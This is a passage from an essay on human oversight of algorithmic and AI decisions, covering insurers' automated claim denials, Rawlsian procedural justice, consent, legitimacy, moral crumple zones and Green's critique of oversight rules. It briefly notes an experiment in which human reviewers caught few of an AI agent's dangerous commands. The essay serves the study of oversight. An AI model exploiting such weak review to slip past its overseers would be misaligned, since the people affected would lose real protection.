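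Several of these duties would not apply to an insurer like Cigna. The federal memorandum binds only agencies, and California's privacy law exempts most medical data that other health privacy laws already protect. The AI Act lists the pricing of health insurance as high-risk but does not clearly include private insurers' decisions on claims. But a separate California law, in force since January 2025, forbids insurers to let AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's history and individual circumstances. However, many employers' health plans fall outside state insurance law.

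In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit by patients against Cigna go forward. Their health plans said a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken this promise by leaving the decision to an algorithm. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had allowed contract claims against UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long patients need care after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth's documents also said clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations were true. Patients could win either case by showing that no doctor really decided, even if some of the denials were correct.

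We do not know how many of Cigna's denials were wrong. A mismatch between treatment and diagnosis can be a good reason not to pay. But a doctor who signs a denial without looking at the case does not make the software's decision more accurate. The right to contest a denial helps only those who use it, and ProPublica reported that Cigna had expected about 5% of patients to appeal.

### Choices that approval makes right

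Suppose Cigna had tested its software and found it more accurate than its doctors. Whether the software should still need a doctor's approval would depend partly on what that approval achieves besides accuracy.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished imperfect from pure procedural justice. A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. It aims to establish whether the defendant committed the crime. The right answer does not depend on the trial, and even a fair trial can get it wrong. Pure procedural justice applies when people freely make a series of fair bets. No particular division of the money is right in advance, and whatever division results is fair because the betting was fair.

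Whether an invoice is a duplicate is like the question of guilt at a trial, because the answer doesn't depend on the decision. The manager's approval is at best evidence of the answer, and if a better check replaced her, the company would lose only that evidence. A traveler's choice between two flights is more like a fair bet, where the process determines the right outcome. If an AI agent finds two flights at the same price, one that leaves early and one that arrives late, neither is the right flight until the traveler approves one.

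Few real choices depend only on preference. If the agent tells a user that a flight is direct when it has a stop, she has not chosen the flight she will actually take. Only she can decide what she prefers, but the agent's facts can be right or wrong. An approval screen for such a choice should therefore present the options accurately and let her choose, rather than recommend one and ask her to confirm it.

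Rawls also pointed out that a fair procedure makes a result fair only if people actually follow the procedure. A division of money is not fair just because fair bets could have produced it. For the same reason, a correct prediction of the traveler's choice is not her choice. If she tells the agent to book whatever it predicts she would like, she has chosen to delegate.

A closely related argument appeals to consent. Surgery without the patient's consent would be an assault even if the operation were clearly a good idea, and consent makes it permissible. Consent has this effect only if the person understands roughly what she is agreeing to and can refuse. It also matters who consents. The traveler consents to her own flight, but the doctor who signs a denial gives the insurer's approval, and the patient has agreed to nothing. The argument therefore supports asking an agent's principal for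 approval much more strongly than requiring a human signature on decisions about other people. For those decisions, the better arguments concern how an institution should treat the people it has power over.

### Dignity and legitimacy

One such argument is that people are entitled to have their situation considered by someone who can understand what is at stake for them. Jerry Mashaw's criticism that *Mathews v. Eldridge* neglects the purposes of fair procedure other than accuracy lends this argument some support. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue more specifically that in a democracy, the people who judge others should themselves be open to judgment. A human judge can imagine standing trial and might one day do so, but software will never stand trial. This would be a reason to keep human judges even if machines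 made fewer mistakes.

Aziz Huq rejects a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), because people can also be biased and unable to explain their decisions. He would rather give people a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. His view is persuasive for a routine insurance claim, where most patients probably care more about getting the right answer than about who gives it. It is less persuasive for a prison sentence, which also expresses a community's condemnation. In either case, a signature after 1.2 seconds does nothing for the person's dignity, because nobody has considered their situation.

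Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that those with power exercise it rightfully, and argues that good performance does not guarantee this belief. Social media companies greatly expanded people's ability to publish and organize, but the public still questioned why a few firms should set the rules for speech. He proposes making rules in institutions that people already recognize, explaining them in familiar terms, and guaranteeing a credible review of contested decisions, none of which requires a human to approve each decision beforehand.

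*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) makes a related argument about government agencies, which justify their power by claiming expertise. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of disabled people's care needs with an algorithm. The algorithm cut one amputee's home care because he had no "foot problems". Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked. Having an official sign each assessment would not have restored the agency's claim to expertise, because the official would not have understood the system either.

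If legitimacy depends on what people believe, an institution can also gain it without deserving it. A patient who reads that a medical director reviewed her claim may accept the result because she imagines a doctor reading her file. The more the signature reassures her, the less likely she is to appeal, even though an appeal might be the only real review her claim would get.

### Who takes the blame

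A human decision-maker also gives people someone to hold responsible. A doctor can lose her license and a manager can lose her job, so both have a reason to take care. People harmed by a decision can also demand an answer from the person who made it. This works only if the person held responsible had some control over the decision.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts emphasized their errors, but automation had also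 left them with little practice for this situation.

A later example shows that the operator may deserve some of the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Federal investigators also blamed the driver's inattention, but they faulted the company for poor safety procedures and for doing too little about the complacency people develop when watching a machine that usually works.

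Elish's objection is strongest when an organization makes someone responsible for a decision without giving them the time or information to judge it. The manager with the duplicate invoice is an example, because the company designed the screen that left out the March payment. The objection is compatible with having human overseers, but it implies that their share of the responsibility should match their control, and that whoever sets the workload and designs the screen should answer for the rest.

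### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He compared what 41 policies expected of overseers with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies then make it easier to adopt flawed systems, because officials can answer any criticism by saying that a human makes the final decision. They also shift responsibility from the agencies and vendors that chose the system to the employees who use it.

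He would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before the system went into use.

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught few of the dangerous commands, but human reviewers with better information can catch more errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had caused a risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. The staff who screened calls were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when its score was wrong. They could compare the score with other information about the family, whereas Cigna's doctors would have had such information about a patient only if they had opened the file.

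Another reply is that lawmakers can write better rules. If a token review counts as no review, as in the UK, an organization gains little legal protection from a nominal overseer. Green could answer that this depends on enforcement. ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, and it took journalists with internal documents to reveal how fast Cigna's doctors were signing. Regulators could make enforcement easier by requiring organizations to record review times and override rates, and to test reviewers with planted errors.

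Green's proposal depends on replacing the duties with a demand for evidence, because if they were only repealed, organizations could use the same flawed systems without any human. Someone independent would also need to check the evidence, to avoid a misleading score like the accuracy rate at the Board of Veterans' Appeals.

Green's argument is most convincing for decisions like benefit claims, where the human is supposed to protect someone else from the system's errors. It is a weak objection to asking the traveler which flight she wants. She may be poor at spotting an agent's mistakes, but the agent still needs her answer because the choice is hers.
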